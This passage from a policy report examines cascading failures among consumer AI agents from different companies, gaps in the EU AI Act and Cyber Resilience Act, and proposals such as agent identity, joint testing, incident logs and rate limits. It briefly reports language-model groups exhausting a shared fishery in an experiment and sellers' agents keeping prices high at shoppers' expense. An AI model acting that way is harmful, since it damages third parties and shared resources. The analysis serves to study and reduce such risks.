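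The open tier fits consumer agents best, because people choose their agents independently, and the agents then interact with or affect one another without any agreement between their makers. Nobody has a list of the participants or can stop them all at once. But a single task can cross all three tiers. When an agent orders groceries and turns on the heating, its maker governs the agent, the shop sets terms for the order, and no company governs the combined effect of a million heating commands.

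Two examples in the report show why the missing authority matters. In one, many agents switch their owners to an electricity supplier that has cut its price slightly. The supplier raises its price to cope, and the agents all move on to the next one, much as the charging agents swapped hours every night. In the other, an experiment, groups of language models shared a limited resource, such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

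Asking companies to hold back voluntarily would probably not solve this, because an agent that takes less of a shared resource leaves more for the others. Reid and colleagues point to research on human communities that have sustained shared resources for a long time. Those communities monitored use, set quotas they could enforce and punished repeated violations more severely. In an open environment, someone would first have to create a body to do these things.

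The report assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction. It leaves interactions between two people's personal agents to future work, although consumer agents are most likely to create this kind.

### The case that most cascades will stop early

There are good reasons to be sceptical of all this, and Reid and colleagues supply much of the evidence. In mid-2026 they found that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents. When one of them handed a request to another, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the customer's original request in full. These limits leave few ways for an error to spread. Companies accepted them because a public mistake would damage their reputation, and banks and insurers also had to satisfy regulators.

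Purchase approvals and refunds similarly limit the damage from many household errands. A company whose agent keeps buying the wrong thing will also lose customers. Lichfield accepts this part of the argument and says that people whose agents book the wrong flights will trust them less next time.

A bank's risk department can refuse to let an agent near its customers, but a person at home approves her own agent, whether or not she has thought about the risk. Her agent may then contact businesses whose systems were tested only with human customers. Reid and colleagues also warn that a failure among agents can spread faster than people can step in, so a company's reviewers may never catch up.

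Commercial incentives also leave a gap, because they mainly encourage companies to protect their own customers. A neighbour who loses power when other people's cars overload a transformer can't punish the agent companies by cancelling a subscription. Some failures are even profitable. If sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers make more money at shoppers' expense.

The sceptics' best evidence is also a little out of date. Reid and colleagues published on 10 August 2026, four weeks before Meta released Muse, and they talked to a selection of companies, not households. Their findings are still a good reason to expect that most faulty purchases and bookings will not spread. They are much less reassuring about tasks that an owner has approved in advance and that use a resource the whole district shares.

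### What the rules cover

The EU's AI Act gives the term "systemic risk" its own meaning. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market or on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.

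This leaves out some failures that would count as systemic for a household. If 300,000 car chargers from many companies caused a blackout by switching on at once in response to the same low price, the event would probably fall outside the definition because no advanced capability would be involved. Conversely, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon can pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no failure spreads from one system to another.

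Developers of these advanced models must assess and reduce the risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Developers that follow it must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also mentions poor coordination or collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, and it calls for testing models with the tools an agent would use. It therefore covers interaction to some extent, but each developer assesses its own model, and nothing requires OpenAI, for example, to test its agents with Meta's.

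A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the courts, or as safety components in certain products. These systems must withstand errors that arise from their interaction with people and other systems. This requirement applies to each system individually and does not cover the combined effect of many systems that each meet it. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

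It is unclear how many consumer agents will count as high-risk. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses in all its documents. People who use their own agents at home have no duties as "deployers", because the Act's definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional use.

The duty to report incidents also starts with a company that can link the harm to its own system or model. The provider of a high-risk system generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents. If agents from five companies together overload a transformer, each company may see only normal evening charging and not link the overload to its own agents.

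The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the devices themselves. It applies to products with a data connection, including the maker's server if the product needs it to work. From 11 September 2026, the law requires manufacturers to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

Two of those later duties address this problem more directly than anything in the AI Act. Manufacturers will have to protect a product's essential functions after an incident, which should encourage local fallback. They will also have to limit the harm their products do to the availability of other devices and networks. However, these are cybersecurity duties, and a thermostat that works as designed has no security flaw to report, even if a million others act at the same moment.

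The United States relies more on voluntary standards. NIST, the federal standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on their security and identity. A common protocol would help agents understand each other's orders, but it would not show what happens when a million of them send one. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that these apply to large developers. The laws might not cover a smaller company with a popular agent.

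### Who must test the interaction?

These rules don't clearly require anyone to test agents from several companies together on real devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly finds that no instrument requires a list of risks for systems in which failures cascade between different providers' agents. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the makers of the tools agents use often fall outside the AI Act's main categories, so even a complete set of reports from model developers would leave gaps.

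The companies that make agents know their own products best, but they have little reason to look for harm to outsiders, and none of them can require a rival to supply its agent for testing. Operators of shared resources have more reason to look. A grid company wants to know how agents will respond to a new night-time price, and a shop wants its website to stay up during a sale. Either could test commercially available agents, but it could not see their internal permission rules or know when they will change.

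A public authority could require the companies to cooperate, and Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office start by pooling the information companies must already provide. Staffing would be a serious problem. In late 2025 the office had about 125 people for all its work, while METR, an independent organisation that focuses on testing what advanced AI agents can do, had 30. METR also offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000 a year, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical staff at the AI Office.

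### Four proposals compared

Proposals for closing this gap include identity checks for agents, joint tests, shared incident reports and limits on how fast agents can act. Each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Proposal | Who could start it | Where it would help most | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Payment networks and large websites | One person running many agents, or a fault that investigators need to trace | Agents with different owners reacting to one price |
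| Joint testing | Agent companies together, or a regulator | Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | Faults that appear only among very large numbers |
| Shared incident reports | A regulator or an industry body | Faults that are likely to recur elsewhere | The first occurrence |
| Rate limits | Anyone who runs a shared service | Surges and endless retries | A false claim that spreads slowly |

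Lichfield suggests a universal ID for agents, similar to the numeric addresses of computers on the internet. An address alone would not be enough, because one person could still register thousands of agents, as Moltbook's inflated count of agents illustrates. Reid and colleagues therefore want each identity to lead back to an accountable person or organisation.

Agent identification already exists in part. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a payment system in Australia that lets the shop and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. For agents in general, the technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult when nobody knows who might still accept it. The main drawback would be a loss of privacy, because proving that each agent belongs to a real person could mean checking passports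 or phone numbers. Identification would not have prevented the flash crash, because the exchange already knew whose account had sent every order.

The laboratory experiments provide good support for joint testing, which can also expose simple misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for 18 units of coffee, with delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July, even though each agent would pass a test on its own.

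The amount of testing needed rises quickly with the number of companies. Agents from five companies can interact in 26 combinations of two or more, and an update to any one company's agent affects 15 of them. Reid and colleagues also warn that tests go out of date as other agents change. A booking agent that passed a test against a few rivals might face dozens six months later. Regularly testing the most popular agents on the tasks that could do the most harm would be more realistic than trying to cover everything.

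Shared incident reports would probably cost less. The best argument for them is still that the engineer's memo about the faulty valve never reached Three Mile Island. For agents, the reports would also need to cover faults that did not spread. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a log that nobody can secretly alter. Companies may resist, because such a log could reveal business secrets or help someone sue them. A regulator could reduce that fear by keeping the reports confidential, but the public would then learn less.

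Rate limits have the strongest practical record. Britain already requires random delays in car chargers, and Amazon's engineers had to limit incoming work before they could clear the backlog in October 2025. A shop or device maker can set a limit on its own. But a limit on each agent does not cap total traffic. A million agents that each send one request a minute still produce almost 17,000 requests a second, so the service also needs an overall limit and a rule for deciding which agents wait.

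Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the trigger for such limits secret so that agents can't plan around it. This might prevent the kind of rush that can precede a trading halt, but it would also make the service less predictable for honest users. A family with a medical device at home needs to know in advance whether its request could be delayed. Publishing the exceptions but not the exact threshold might be a reasonable compromise.

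Stopping some failures would require several companies to halt their agents at once. Stock exchanges have rules for coordinated halts, and cybersecurity teams already coordinate their responses to attacks. Companies that run agents have no forum to agree on a joint halt, and Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one. An engineer who sees a cascade beginning might hesitate to stop it, because a false alarm could leave her company paying for other people's lost business.
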